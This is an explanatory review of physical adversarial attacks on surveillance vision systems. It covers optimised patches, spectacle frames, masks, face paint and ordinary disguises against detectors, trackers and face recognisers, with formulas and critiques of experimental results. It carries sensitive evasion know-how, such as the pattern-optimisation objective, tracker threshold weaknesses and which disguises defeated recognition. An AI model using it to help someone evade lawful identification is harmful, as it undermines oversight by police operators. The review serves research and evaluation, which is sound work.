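# Physical and behavioural adversarial designs against automated surveillance and recognition: how they work and where they fail

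## How recognition cameras decide and how designs mislead them

Automated surveillance systems use trained models to find people and vehicles in camera images, follow them from frame to frame, identify them and classify what they are doing. A trained model is a program with internal numbers, often millions, that a computer has adjusted until the program's outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. These models make mistakes by accident, but people can also cause mistakes on purpose. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained model give a wrong output. A physical adversarial example is made as a real object or worn on the body, such as printed spectacle frames, a patterned shirt or a sticker on a road sign, and a camera must capture it before the model receives it. Unusual ways of walking or moving can cause the same kinds of error without any object.

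The earliest adversarial examples for neural networks, from 2013, were digital images whose pixel values had been changed, usually by too little for a person to notice. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) dates the move to physical examples to 2016, when Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed such images, photographed them with a phone and found that a classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong. Masks, make-up and LED glasses can also defeat recognition, but their designers work by hand and guesswork, while most of the newer designs use patterns found by a computer search.

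### One person's path through the system

Face recognition depends on how much detail the camera captures. According to British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), current systems typically need between 20 and 100 pixels between the centres of a person's eyes, so the zone in which recognition works is generally smaller than the camera's field of view. Someone who stays outside that zone avoids recognition without misleading any model.

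The image goes next to a person detector, a model that draws a box around each person it finds and gives each box a confidence score. One example is YOLOv2, an older detector that researchers still use as a test target. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) explains that YOLOv2 reduces the image to a grid with a resolution 32 times smaller and makes five predictions for each cell. An image 416 pixels square therefore yields a 13-by-13 grid and 845 candidate boxes. Each candidate has a position, a size, a probability that it contains any object (the objectness score) and a score for each class, such as "person" or "dog". The software then discards weak boxes and duplicates. Evasion here means that the software keeps no box on the woman, or keeps one with the wrong label.

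A tracker links the surviving boxes across frames into one path for each person. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) predicts where each box should lie in the next frame, measures how far each new box overlaps the prediction, and pairs the best matches. Most earlier trackers discarded every box that scored below a cut-off such as 0.5 before matching. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who passes behind someone else: the score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1, and the path breaks off. ByteTrack adds a second round of matching, in which a weak box can continue an existing path if it lies where the tracker expected it. It also keeps a lost path for 30 frames, about a second of ordinary video, in case the person reappears. A weak box cannot start a new path, so a pattern that lowers the score from the first frame should work better against ByteTrack than one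 that lowers it halfway through a scene. *ByteTraX* (O'Shea-Wheller, 2026) drops the split between strong and weak boxes, on the ground that confidence alone cannot reliably separate true detections from false ones. A design evades a tracker by breaking the path, so that the tracker counts the person as someone new, or by making it swap the person's identity with that of someone nearby.

Identification means working out who a person is. Face recognition software converts the person's face into a list of numbers called a template and scores its similarity to the template of each person on a watchlist. Someone may try to avoid being recognised, which researchers call dodging, or to be recognised as a particular other person, which they call impersonation. Gait recognition is meant to identify people by their body shape and the way they walk.

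Some systems instead analyse what a person is doing. Action recognition assigns a video of a person to one of a fixed list of activities, and anomaly detection flags whatever departs from a learned model of normal activity. *Médaille d'or de la surveillance pour la France* (2024), an article from the French human rights league (LDH), describes a law in force since May 2023 that permitted a trial of similar software around the Paris Olympics, with alerts on "predetermined events" that might signal a risk. To evade such software, a person has to get the activity classified as harmless or keep it within the range that the software treats as normal.

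The last stage is the alert and its review by a person. Under the British Transport Police policy, a possible match puts the camera image and the watchlist image side by side in front of a trained operator or officer, who decides whether to approach the person. Nobody may act on an alert alone. Evading the whole system therefore means that no alert appears or that a human dismisses a correct one. A pattern that hides the woman from a detector leaves her visible to anyone watching the screen, and a garish one may attract attention. The pattern could still matter because often nobody is watching. According to LDH, the French interior ministry justified the software by saying there were too many images for people to view usefully.

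### Scores and thresholds

The confidence threshold is the score below which a system discards a detection or a match. Suppose a detector gives a woman a score of 0.90 in a plain shirt and 0.40 in a patterned one. The system misses her in the patterned shirt if the threshold is 0.50 but still finds her if it is 0.25, even though the pattern lowers her score by the same amount in both cases. A claim that a shirt "works" therefore means little unless it states the threshold.

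Confidence thresholds differ widely in practice. The newest YOLO detector from the software company Ultralytics keeps boxes with confidence above 0.25 by default, while Thys and colleagues chose 0.4 as a reasonable threshold for their tests on YOLOv2. The two figures are not directly comparable because confidence, according to Ultralytics, ranks boxes and is not a calibrated probability, so a box scored 0.40 is not necessarily correct 40% of the time.

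An operator could set the threshold very low and catch almost everyone, but the system would also draw boxes around coats, posters and shadows. Face recognition has the same trade-off, and the stakes are higher because a false match can lead an officer to stop the wrong person. In *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, the BBC correspondent Sonja Jessup reports that London's Metropolitan Police matched her to her photograph at 0.7 in a demonstration, and that officers told her they treat anything under 0.64 as unreliable. For another algorithm, Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* summarises tests of operational fairness at settings of 50, 55 and 63. The choice of threshold is also partly political. According to documents quoted in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition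 technology*, briefly raising the threshold of a police face-matching system greatly reduced bias by race, age and gender, but forces complained that the searches had become less useful.

Raising a face-match threshold also makes it easier for someone in a disguise to dodge recognition, because she needs a smaller drop in similarity to her own photograph. Impersonation gets harder because it requires a closer likeness to someone else's photograph.

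### Computing a pattern

A model is a function $h$ that turns an image $x$ into an output $y$. A digital adversarial example adds a change $\sigma$, limited in size so that it stays invisible, such that $h(x+\sigma)\neq y$. Nguyen and colleagues point out that physical designs have to give up invisibility, since printing and photography wipe out very faint changes. The designer instead uses a conspicuous pattern $p$, confined to a shirt or a sticker, that has to remain effective after being printed and photographed.

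Surviving one photograph is not enough, because the person turns and walks and the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered this with a method they named expectation over transformation: instead of optimising the pattern for one view, optimise its average effect over many randomly drawn views. For a pattern meant to hide a person from a detector, the problem becomes

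$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[S(t(x,p))\big]+\alpha L_{\text{print}}(p)+\beta L_{\text{smooth}}(p)\Big)$$

$x$ is a photograph of a person, and $t$ is a random draw of angle, distance, light and print colour. $t(x,p)$ is the photograph with the pattern pasted on under those conditions, and $S$ is the highest score the detector gives to a person in it. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over photographs and draws, and $\arg\min$ means the pattern that makes the whole expression smallest. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the two penalties count.

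Averaging scores across directions affects which pattern the method prefers. For example, if pattern A scores 0.05 from the front but 0.85 from the left and right, and pattern B scores 0.40 from all three directions, the method prefers B because A averages 0.58. At a threshold of 0.50, B hides its wearer from all three directions. At 0.25, B fails from all three, while A still works from the front. Whether a lower average score is a good measure of evasion therefore depends on the threshold, which the designer may not know.

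$L_{\text{print}}$ is the penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In the form that Thys and colleagues use, it is

$$L_{\text{print}}(p)=\sum_{i}\min_{c\in C}|p_i-c|$$

where $p_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$ and $C$ is a set of printable colours. Each pixel adds its distance to the nearest printable colour, so a pixel that already has one adds nothing and a fluorescent green may add a lot. $L_{\text{smooth}}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine speckle that a camera would blur.

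To find a pattern, a computer starts with random noise, pastes it onto photographs of people under random conditions and runs the detector. It calculates how a slight change in each pixel of the pattern would affect the detector's score, then adjusts all the pixels to lower the total score. It repeats the process with the updated pattern, leaving the detector unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues tested the principle on objects rather than people. Their formula raises the probability of a chosen wrong answer, instead of lowering a score, and penalises visible change. To make an image classifier label a 3D-printed turtle "rifle", they let the simulated object turn to any angle, varied the light by a factor of 0.5 to 2, and varied the strength of each colour channel by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3 to allow for printing errors. The classifier labelled 82 of 100 photographs from many viewpoints "rifle"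 and only 2 correctly, which is strong evidence that a physical object can mislead a model from nearly all sides. But the simulated camera distance ran only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas a person walking towards a surveillance camera may start many times farther from it than she finishes. The method offers no guarantee outside the chosen range, and a wider range generally requires a more visible change.

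### Access to the model, and transfer

The calculation requires the detector's internal numbers, and a designer who can inspect them has white-box access. A designer with black-box access cannot inspect them, but can sometimes submit many images and estimate from the outputs how the score responds to each change. Otherwise, the designer builds the pattern against a model they can inspect and hopes that it also works on the hidden one. This carry-over is called transfer.

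Nguyen and colleagues regard transfer, where a pattern made against one model also works on another, as what makes black-box attacks a real threat, but it is far from automatic. Thys and colleagues found that their patterns did not transfer well to detectors with a completely different architecture, such as Faster R-CNN, and suggested optimising against several architectures at once. Like many researchers, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, compute the pattern with full knowledge of one detector and expect it to work on others they have not seen. A passer-by normally doesn't know which model a camera uses, and the model can change without notice when the operator updates the software.

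### What is lost between file and camera

A pattern that works as a digital file weakens as it passes through a printer, the air and a lens to reach the model. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, examined these losses for stickers on vehicle roofs viewed by a drone camera. The printer can produce only a limited range of colours, and the roof has limited flat space. Distance also removes fine detail. Their sticker had 256 dots across two metres, but each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so each pixel spanned about seven dots and the whole design was roughly 36 pixels wide in the image.

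Bagley and colleagues describe the same effect for patterns on people. As distance grows, neighbouring colours mix, and the pattern loses whatever influence depended on sharp contrasts between them. They counter this by grouping pixels into larger blocks of one colour during optimisation. Folds in the cloth and the movement of walking also distort a pattern that was flat on the screen. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reviews research which found that differences in how cameras turn raw sensor readings into a picture can strongly affect whether an attack still works.

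In simulation, restricting a pattern to printable colours does not always make it less effective. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to learn what their printer could produce, then compared patterns restricted to those colours with patterns drawn from an evenly spaced digital set. The restriction raised the simulated net success rate on three of six models that label each pixel of an image, and lowered it on two of four detectors. When they printed the stickers and photographed them, they detected no transfer, but the test was small. It could rule out only success rates above 0.133, so the result is consistent with both a complete failure and the modest rate of 0.121 that the simulation had predicted.

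### Why the models are vulnerable

Researchers have two main explanations and have not settled how much each contributes. One is that models rely on features that predict the right label but are fragile. Models learn to use anything in the training images that correlates with the label, including faint textures that people ignore, and a designer can reverse those textures without changing what a person sees. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave the best-known evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered images so that a model mistook them for another class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new model only on these images. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, but the new model classified ordinary images far better than chance, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. This explanation would also account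 for transfer, since different models trained on similar images can learn the same fragile features.

Athalye and colleagues found that when the classifier did not label the turtle "rifle", it often labelled it "revolver" or "holster". This also suggests that the texture carried evidence of guns in general, rather than exploiting a quirk of one label.

The other explanation is that adversarial patterns differ too much from the training data. Photographs of streets and stations cover a tiny part of all possible images, and training determines a model's behaviour only near that part. Very few people in those photographs wear a computed pattern in saturated colours across the chest, so the model has to extrapolate, and a search through millions of variations will find patterns on which it does so badly. This seems the more natural explanation for large, loud patches, while the evidence of Ilyas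 and colleagues comes from small digital changes.

If patterned shirts fool the model because they are unfamiliar, adding them to the training images should largely fix the problem, at least for similar shirts. But if the cause is the model's use of fragile features, designers can keep finding new patterns for as long as it relies on them.

### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which a design causes the intended error, so it depends on what researchers count as a trial. Suppose the woman in the patterned shirt walks past once, the camera records 100 frames, and the detector misses her in 90. If each frame is a trial, the success rate is 90 per cent. If each video is a trial, and counts as a success when the detector misses her in most of its frames, the rate is 100 per cent, based on one video. If the whole event is a trial, the design failed if the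 other ten frames were enough to raise an alert.

Police measure recognition rates by event. The British Transport Police policy defines the true recognition rate as the number of correct alerts divided by the number of times people on the watchlist pass through the zone. Officers and staff who volunteer for a test watchlist provide the known passes, and nine correct alerts in ten passes give a rate of 90 per cent. Experimenters more often count frames or short staged trials. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, so a single trial changes a rate by five percentage points. The patch did best at "moderate" distances of 1 to 1.5 metres, which is closer than most surveillance cameras are to the people they film.

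A success rate should also be compared with a baseline. Detectors fail to report some of the objects present even when nobody is trying to mislead them, and a large plain card held in front of the body can raise this miss rate just by covering part of the body. Shrestha and colleagues therefore scored each sticker against a control sticker of the same size, and found that the mere presence of an object explained most of the raw success against detectors.

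*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) arranges such tests in levels. The lowest level uses digital images and a single model. The next levels use printed designs at short range in a laboratory, then vary the distance and camera. Higher levels test designs over time with a tracker running, and the highest tests them against visible-light and thermal cameras together. Most papers use only the lower levels.

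## Printed spectacles, masks and face paint against face recognition

In 2016, *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, tested spectacle frames printed with a computed pattern. Three people wore the frames at short range indoors, and face recognisers usually misidentified them as someone else. Most later work on faces has followed the model of this experiment, and researchers have since moved the pattern to hats, masks, foreheads and painted skin.

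### From a face to a list of numbers

*Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual steps in face recognition. A detector finds and crops the face, and software aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then computes the template, or embedding, which is a list of often several hundred numbers. Training adjusts the network so that two photographs of the same person produce similar embeddings and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. Recognition depends only on comparing these lists, and no single number represents a simple feature such as the width of a nose.

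The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

where $u$ is the embedding of the new photograph and $v$ the stored one. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers. A woman's template is (1, 0, 0), a stranger's is (0, 1, 0), and today's photograph of the woman gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). Her similarity to herself is 0.8, well above a threshold of, say, 0.38. A pattern that moves the embedding to (0.28, 0, 0.96) cuts the similarity to 0.28, and the system reports an unknown person, which is a dodge. One that moves it to (0.28, 0.96, 0) makes her match the stranger at 0.96, which is an impersonation. Dodging is easier because almost any direction away from her own template will do.

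A pattern on a small part of the face can disrupt face recognition because every number in the embedding depends on pixels from the whole picture. Each changed pixel inside the frames or mask shifts the similarity score only a little, but the shifts from thousands of pixels add up.

### The spectacle frames of 2016

Sharif and colleagues started from one of the best face recognisers then published, a 39-layer network that could identify 2,622 celebrities. To test real wearers, they kept the first 37 layers, which extract features from a face, and trained new final layers on celebrities and members of their own laboratory. One version covered ten people and the other 143. Unlike a watchlist system, which compares embeddings, both versions gave each person on a fixed list a probability and chose the person with the highest. A dodge succeeded if anyone else on the list ranked first.

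The researchers first altered photographs digitally and found that invisible changes across the whole face always worked. But those changes averaged only 1.7 units per pixel, too small to survive printing and scanning, which introduced an average error of 22.9. They therefore used conspicuous colours on spectacle frames, which people have an ordinary reason to wear. The frames covered about 6.5 per cent of the face image, or roughly 3,300 pixels. Optimising the colours over a set of photographs of the wearer, with the frames shifted and tilted slightly each time, took about four hours on a laptop. Printing a pair on glossy paper cost 22 cents.

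Three of the researchers wore the frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a windowless room, kept a neutral expression and changed pose slightly while a colleague took 30 to 50 photographs per session. Without frames, both recognisers identified the wearer correctly in every photograph. With frames, the success rates by photograph were as follows.

| Recogniser | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
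|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | B | 97% | Wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | C | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, an impersonation counts as a success only if the target's probability passed a cut-off of 0.85 for the smaller recogniser or 0.90 for the larger. Sharif and colleagues chose these cut-offs to balance security against convenience. With them applied, two of the six impersonations failed completely and only two were unaffected. Since the researchers drew the targets at random, the spread suggests that success depends heavily on who is impersonating whom.

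Wearer C needed larger frames, covering 10 per cent of the image, to reach his 80 per cent. With the standard frames he did not dodge the ten-person recogniser in any photograph. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the recogniser had learned to associate glasses with him because he was the only laboratory member in its training set who wore them.

The comparison photographs for the dodging tests show the wearers without frames, so the results cannot separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of wearing thick-rimmed glasses. The impersonations are better evidence for the pattern, because plain frames would be unlikely to make a recogniser identify a man as John Malkovich in every photograph. The designers also had full access to both recognisers and to photographs of each wearer.

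Their test on a commercial service, Face++, was digital only. They trained it to recognise the same ten people, then submitted photographs with coloured frames drawn on and used the scores it returned to improve the colours. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries. Randomly coloured frames also dodged recognition in several images, which adds to the doubt about the dodging results for worn frames. A passer-by could not refine frames through repeated queries to a street camera, because they cannot send it trial pictures and read its scores.

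In a follow-up, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a second network to produce adversarial spectacles. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) reports that the recogniser gave the wrong identity in 81 per cent of video frames even in the least successful attempt at concealment, though the experiments were again small.

### A patterned mask in a corridor

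Zolfi and colleagues worked on an attack closer to surveillance conditions, using a pattern that covered a fabric face mask. They optimised a single design for all wearers, using 500 photographs of 100 people. During optimisation, they used a 3D model of each face to curve the digital mask around the nose and cheeks. The finished pattern resembles the lower half of a face.

Thirty volunteers each walked down a long corridor past a network camera seven times, wearing different masks or none, and did not have to hold a pose. The recogniser used ArcFace, a 2019 training method that *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) still describes as the most prevalent in research on hiding faces. The designers had full knowledge of the model and set the similarity threshold at 0.38, where it would wrongly accept 1 per cent of strangers. They also included digitally masked photographs in each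 volunteer's stored embedding, which made the test harder for their own designs.

When volunteers wore no mask, the system recognised them in 75 per cent of the frames in which it found a face. The rate fell to 53 per cent with an ordinary blue mask and 55 per cent with a mask of random colours. It was 31 per cent with a mask printed with the lower half of a man's face, 28 per cent with a woman's, and 6 per cent with the computed pattern on fabric.

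Judging by these controls, covering the face accounts for about 22 points of the total fall of 69 percentage points. Printing someone else's mouth and chin on the mask, without any optimisation, adds roughly 22 to 25 points to the fall, and the computed pattern adds a similar amount. Measured by frames, optimisation produced only about a third of the effect.

The results differ when counted per person walking past rather than per frame. The system named someone only if it recognised them in seven frames out of a window of ten. Under that rule, it identified at least 25 of the 30 volunteers in every control condition, including those with printed faces, but only one of the 30 in the computed mask. The ordinary masks reduced the number of frames in which the system recognised the wearer, but usually left enough to identify them. For a system with this rule, nearly all the practical benefit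 came from the optimisation.

The designers later ran other recognisers on the recorded faces, and these failed to a similar degree. This is decent evidence that the attack transfers between recognisers, although the others had much the same architecture as the original. In digital tests, a pattern made on a 100-layer network reduced average similarity to about 0.1 on that network, about 0.17 on a related 50-layer network and about 0.28 on a related 18-layer one, so the effect weakened as the networks became less alike.

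Zolfi and colleagues tested a simple defence in which software drew a plain blue mask over the patterned one in the video frames before recognition. The recognition rate rose from 6 to 57 per cent, about the same as with a real blue mask. An operator who expects patterned masks can therefore remove most of the pattern's effect without retraining the recogniser, leaving mainly the effect of the mask covering the face.

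A test of printed forehead patches shows why claims of transfer also need a control. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a grey pattern using only the similarity scores that an ArcFace recogniser returned. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72 per cent of frames, and FaceNet, an older recogniser not used in the design, did so in 92 to 99 per cent. Most of the apparent transfer to FaceNet may reflect how easily any other person's forehead causes it to fail. In digital tests on one photo collection, pasting a stranger's forehead onto the photograph defeated FaceNet in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for the computed patch. For ArcFace the figures were 6 and 81 per cent.

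### Face paint on twenty people

A printed pattern requires a printer and, in the case of spectacles, hours of computation for each wearer. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) set out to design a pattern that anyone could paint on. They restricted the search to stripes and chevrons defined by their colours, band width and angle. Bands had to be at least a sixteenth of the image wide, because dozens of thin lines are hard to paint accurately. One version of the search allowed any colour, and another allowed only colours close to a fixed list. With so few values to adjust, the designer loses the fine control over individual pixels that made the spectacles work, but the pattern tolerates small painting errors. In simulation, small changes in colour, width and angle mostly altered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

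They tested ten openly available recognisers. Seven were convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and three were based on transformers, which can relate distant parts of the face directly. The selection is wider and more recent than in the spectacle or mask experiments. They optimised patterns by computer on four of the recognisers and then tried them on the others.

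For a more realistic simulation, the researchers had GPT-5.2 paint the patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. The best pattern, a set of chevrons in unrestricted colours, cut average recognition accuracy across the ten models to 26 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for a random pattern.

They then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, in good, steady light. Accuracy was 99.5 per cent on bare faces, 94.9 per cent with the random pattern, 82.8 per cent with the best stripes in restricted colours and 80.2 per cent with the best chevrons. The random pattern thus lowered accuracy by about 5 points and optimising the design lowered it by up to another 15, but on average the recognisers still got four comparisons in five right.

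Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute the simulation's error to easy test conditions. The photographs were clear and each person's were all taken on the same day, so the similarity scores were high enough that the paint could lower them a long way without crossing the threshold. The image generator probably also contributed to the error. The random pattern lowered similarity by about 11 points in the generated pictures but by less than 5 on skin, which suggests that the generator exaggerates the effect of any paint, perhaps by subtly altering the face underneath.

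The simulation also predicted poorly which recognisers would fail. A 100-layer convolutional network scored 12 per cent on the generated pictures but 95 per cent on the painted volunteers, where it was the second most accurate of the ten. The two FaceNet models did badly on both, falling to 55 and 49 per cent on real faces. All three transformers stayed above 90 per cent, including the one used to optimise the winning chevrons. Knowing the target model helped little here, although it had greatly helped the designers of the spectacles.

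### Tests on commercial recognisers

Several of the painted volunteers reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a strict matching threshold because a false match is so serious, and that this would make dodging easier. They did not count the failures or compare them with random paint, so the reports are only weak evidence.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial face-recognition camera from an unnamed maker, without knowing which recognition model it used. Five volunteers held a phone near the mouth, displaying a pattern computed for them using three open recognisers. The best method stopped the camera from identifying the volunteer correctly in 56 per cent of trials. Black, white or randomly patterned screens did not prevent recognition, so covering the mouth was not enough.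 The method of Zolfi and colleagues succeeded in 28 per cent of trials, far below its near-total success in the corridor test. The comparison is slightly unfair because a phone screen covers less of the face than a mask and cannot follow its shape, but the unknown model very likely explains part of the drop.

The sample is small. Five patterns per person and five trials per pattern should give 125 trials for each method, but every reported rate is a multiple of 4 per cent, which is equally consistent with 25 scored results. The setting was access control, where the user stands close to the camera and faces it. For Face++, Leonenkova and colleagues report only similarity scores, between 0.755 and 0.804 for the five methods they compared. They give no threshold, so it is unclear whether any method dodged recognition.

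Other designs stop the system from finding a face, so that it never computes an embedding. For *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recruited 17 people to test printed cheek patches on four brands of phone, a laptop, two commercial apps and a surveillance camera with a temperature sensor. The researchers did not know which models the commercial systems used. The devices still found faces with random patches but missed those with computed patches, though the researchers show these results only in pictures and give no counts. Their counts come from open research detectors at very short range. In demonstration videos, the detector found the patched face in 0.5 per cent of frames at 30 centimetres, 1.7 per cent at 60 and 5.4 per cent at 90. Because detection rose with distance, the patch may do much worse against a ceiling camera. The researchers also acknowledge that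 a human observer may notice it.

Wei and colleagues conclude that flat accessories have generally worked less well against commercial systems, and that anti-spoofing software, which checks for a live face, can detect them. Their survey reports that a disguise printed in three dimensions, a textured mesh worn on the face, evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. People also approach these systems deliberately and at close range. Wei and colleagues found no standard benchmark for physical designs that combines video from several angles with different kinds of camera, and no studies of how well a design carries over between systems when operators change their thresholds.

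## Ordinary disguises tested on people walking past cameras

Most of the spectacles, masks and face paint in the experiments above carried patterns that a computer had optimised to fool a face recogniser. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, tested disguises that needed no such computation. They asked product designers what they would wear to avoid recognition, made some of the most promising designs and filmed volunteers wearing them as they walked towards cameras. In the main evaluation, in July 2023, the software failed to identify most wearers of several disguises. In January 2024, newer models identified most of the same people in the same videos.

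### Seven disguises from 120 ideas

Six designers produced 120 ideas in a two-hour workshop, without being briefed on what face recognition could do. The researchers merged similar ideas, kept 50, and tried most of them on themselves in spring 2021. They used DeepFace, a free package that contains several face recognition models. An idea passed only if it defeated every combination of camera and model they tried, and 19 did.

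The disguises that worked hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks and false facial parts that left this area visible failed, including a mask with a fake nose and mouth. Similarly, in the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues, masks printed with an unoptimised lower face seldom stopped the system from identifying the wearer. Most make-up also failed, though one geometric design worked.

The researchers then built seven disguises for volunteers. Three were snoods, tubes of thin tights fabric pulled up over the face, printed with lines, blobs or crosses. The fourth was safety goggles, added after a colleague in dusty goggles could not unlock a phone. The other three used light: glasses that shone it towards the camera, a straw "halo" hat with white LEDs under the brim, and a "rainbow" cap that cast moving colours on the face. For comfort, they had replaced the lights and projections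 that worked best in the laboratory with milder ones, a decision they later called a mistake.

Volunteers wore the light-up items with the lights on and with them off, so the unlit trials show how much of the effect comes from the hat or frame alone. Nobody wore a plain snood, so the test cannot separate the effect of the printed pattern from that of the fabric over the face.

### The hall, the corridor and the gate

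Fourteen white volunteers first walked through three settings. In a large hall, the camera looked down from a corner near the four-metre ceiling, much like CCTV in a public building. In a corridor, it pointed down from above a door, and a row of spotlights made the light on walkers' faces change quickly. At a gate, it faced the walker directly, as at passport control.

At the gate, both recognisers in this test identified every bare face. In the hall and corridor, only one, Facenet512, identified more than 70 per cent of bare faces. In the hall, it exceeded 70 per cent only for bare faces and the unlit halo hat. A high camera and uneven light therefore hampered recognition even without disguises, so it is hard to say how much the disguises added in those two places.

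In the corridor, Facenet512 identified more than 70 per cent of people wearing the lined snood. The same snood was later the most effective disguise at the gate, even though the gate was supposed to be the easier setting for the software. With 14 people, this difference may be due to chance or the lighting, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact ranking of the disguises.

Petrelli and colleagues used only the gate for the main evaluation because it was the hardest test for the disguises. The 39 volunteers were 22 white people, nine Indians and eight Nigerians. Each walked once with a bare face and ten times in disguise (lit and unlit items are counted separately), which gave 429 clips.

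### Fifty-four configurations and a vote

The software compared each clip with one good frontal photograph of each volunteer. The researchers ran it in 54 configurations, combining three face detectors, six recognition models and three ways of measuring the distance between embeddings.

These are not 54 independent tests. One of the distance measures is cosine similarity. Another first scales both embeddings to length 1 and then takes the straight-line distance between them, and for such embeddings

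$$|u-v|^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$$

The smaller the distance, the higher the cosine, so both measures always rank the same stored face first. They can differ only in the cut-off the software sets for accepting a match.

The software sampled two frames per second, matched each face it found to a stored identity and labelled the clip with the identity it had matched most often. The paper calls this a majority vote, but an identity can win with less than half the matches. For example, four out of ten are enough if no other identity has more than three. Accuracy is the share of clips the software labelled correctly.

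This rule is much more lenient than the one in the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues, where the system had to recognise someone in seven frames out of ten. In the best 2024 result for white volunteers in the lined snood, the software matched only 48 per cent of the faces it found to the right person, but the vote gave the right person in 76 per cent of clips. Under the seven-in-ten rule, the software would probably have named far fewer people.

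### The drop and the recovery

For the 2024 test, the researchers chose three newer recognisers. The strongest was QMagFace, which accounts for image quality, including lighting and pose, when it compares two faces. The table gives the percentage accuracy for white volunteers at the gate. The last two columns use a single configuration based on QMagFace, first with the 39 volunteers on file and then with about 3,000 people.

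| Disguise | Best of 54 configurations, 2023 | Best newer configuration, 2024 | QMagFace, 39 on file | QMagFace, about 3,000 on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Snood with crosses | 48 | 95 | 95 | 68 |
| Snood with blobs | 33 | 90 | 71 | 30 |
| Snood with lines | 18 | 76 | 62 | 20 |
| Goggles | 40 | 68 | 50 | 24 |
| Glasses, lit | 59 | 73 | 55 | 57 |
| Rainbow cap, lit | 68 | 76 | 57 | 65 |
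| Halo hat, lit | 55 | 45 | 32 | 24 |

The first two columns show a large recovery against the snoods, and nothing in the paper suggests that anyone trained the newer models on them. General improvements in handling poor images seem to have been enough. Some of the 2024 configurations also used different face detectors, so the recogniser may not account for the whole recovery.

Each figure in those columns comes from the configuration that did best against that disguise. An operator normally runs one configuration and cannot switch to a better one for each disguise. Several of the 2023 configurations identified nobody in a snood. Fixing the newer configuration in advance lowers the 2024 figure for the blob snood from 90 to 71 per cent.

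The 33 per cent for the blob snood in 2023 is also misleading. The configuration behind it registered only six faces in all the white volunteers' clips. Even if those were six different people, all correctly named, they would make up only 27 per cent of the 22 volunteers. The calculation must leave out clips in which the software found no usable face, so a configuration that misses nearly everyone can rank as the "best".

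Petrelli and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to one strong configuration from each year, rather than choosing a different one for each disguise. In the 2023 configuration, the lined snood cut the odds of a correct identification to about a twentieth of those for a bare face. In the 2024 one, it cut them to about a quarter. Goggles cut them to about a quarter in both years, and the newer software identified more people in goggles because it was better at identifying faces generally. 404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* suggests that people may already own the most effective gear, and the goggles results give that some support.

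### More people on file

With 39 people on file, the software may need only a few visible features to tell the wearer from the other 38. A surveillance watchlist can hold thousands of people, so the researchers added faces from Labelled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs, to bring the total to about 3,000.

With 3,000 people to choose from, the newer software recognised bare faces almost as well as before, but it lost most of its improvement against two of the snoods. Accuracy for white volunteers fell from 62 to 20 per cent with the lined snood and from 71 to 30 per cent with the blob snood, close to the best figures from 2023. The older models had only 39 people to choose from, however, and might have done worse with 3,000. Even so, the newer software could reliably recognise people in these two snoods only when it had few candidates.

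A longer list can also improve accuracy, because the software names the person it matches in the most frames. Suppose it matches four frames to the right woman and five to one wrong man, so it names the man. If two of the man's frames instead match someone added to the list, he is left with three and the software names the woman. This may be why accuracy with the lit rainbow cap rose from 57 to 65 per cent.

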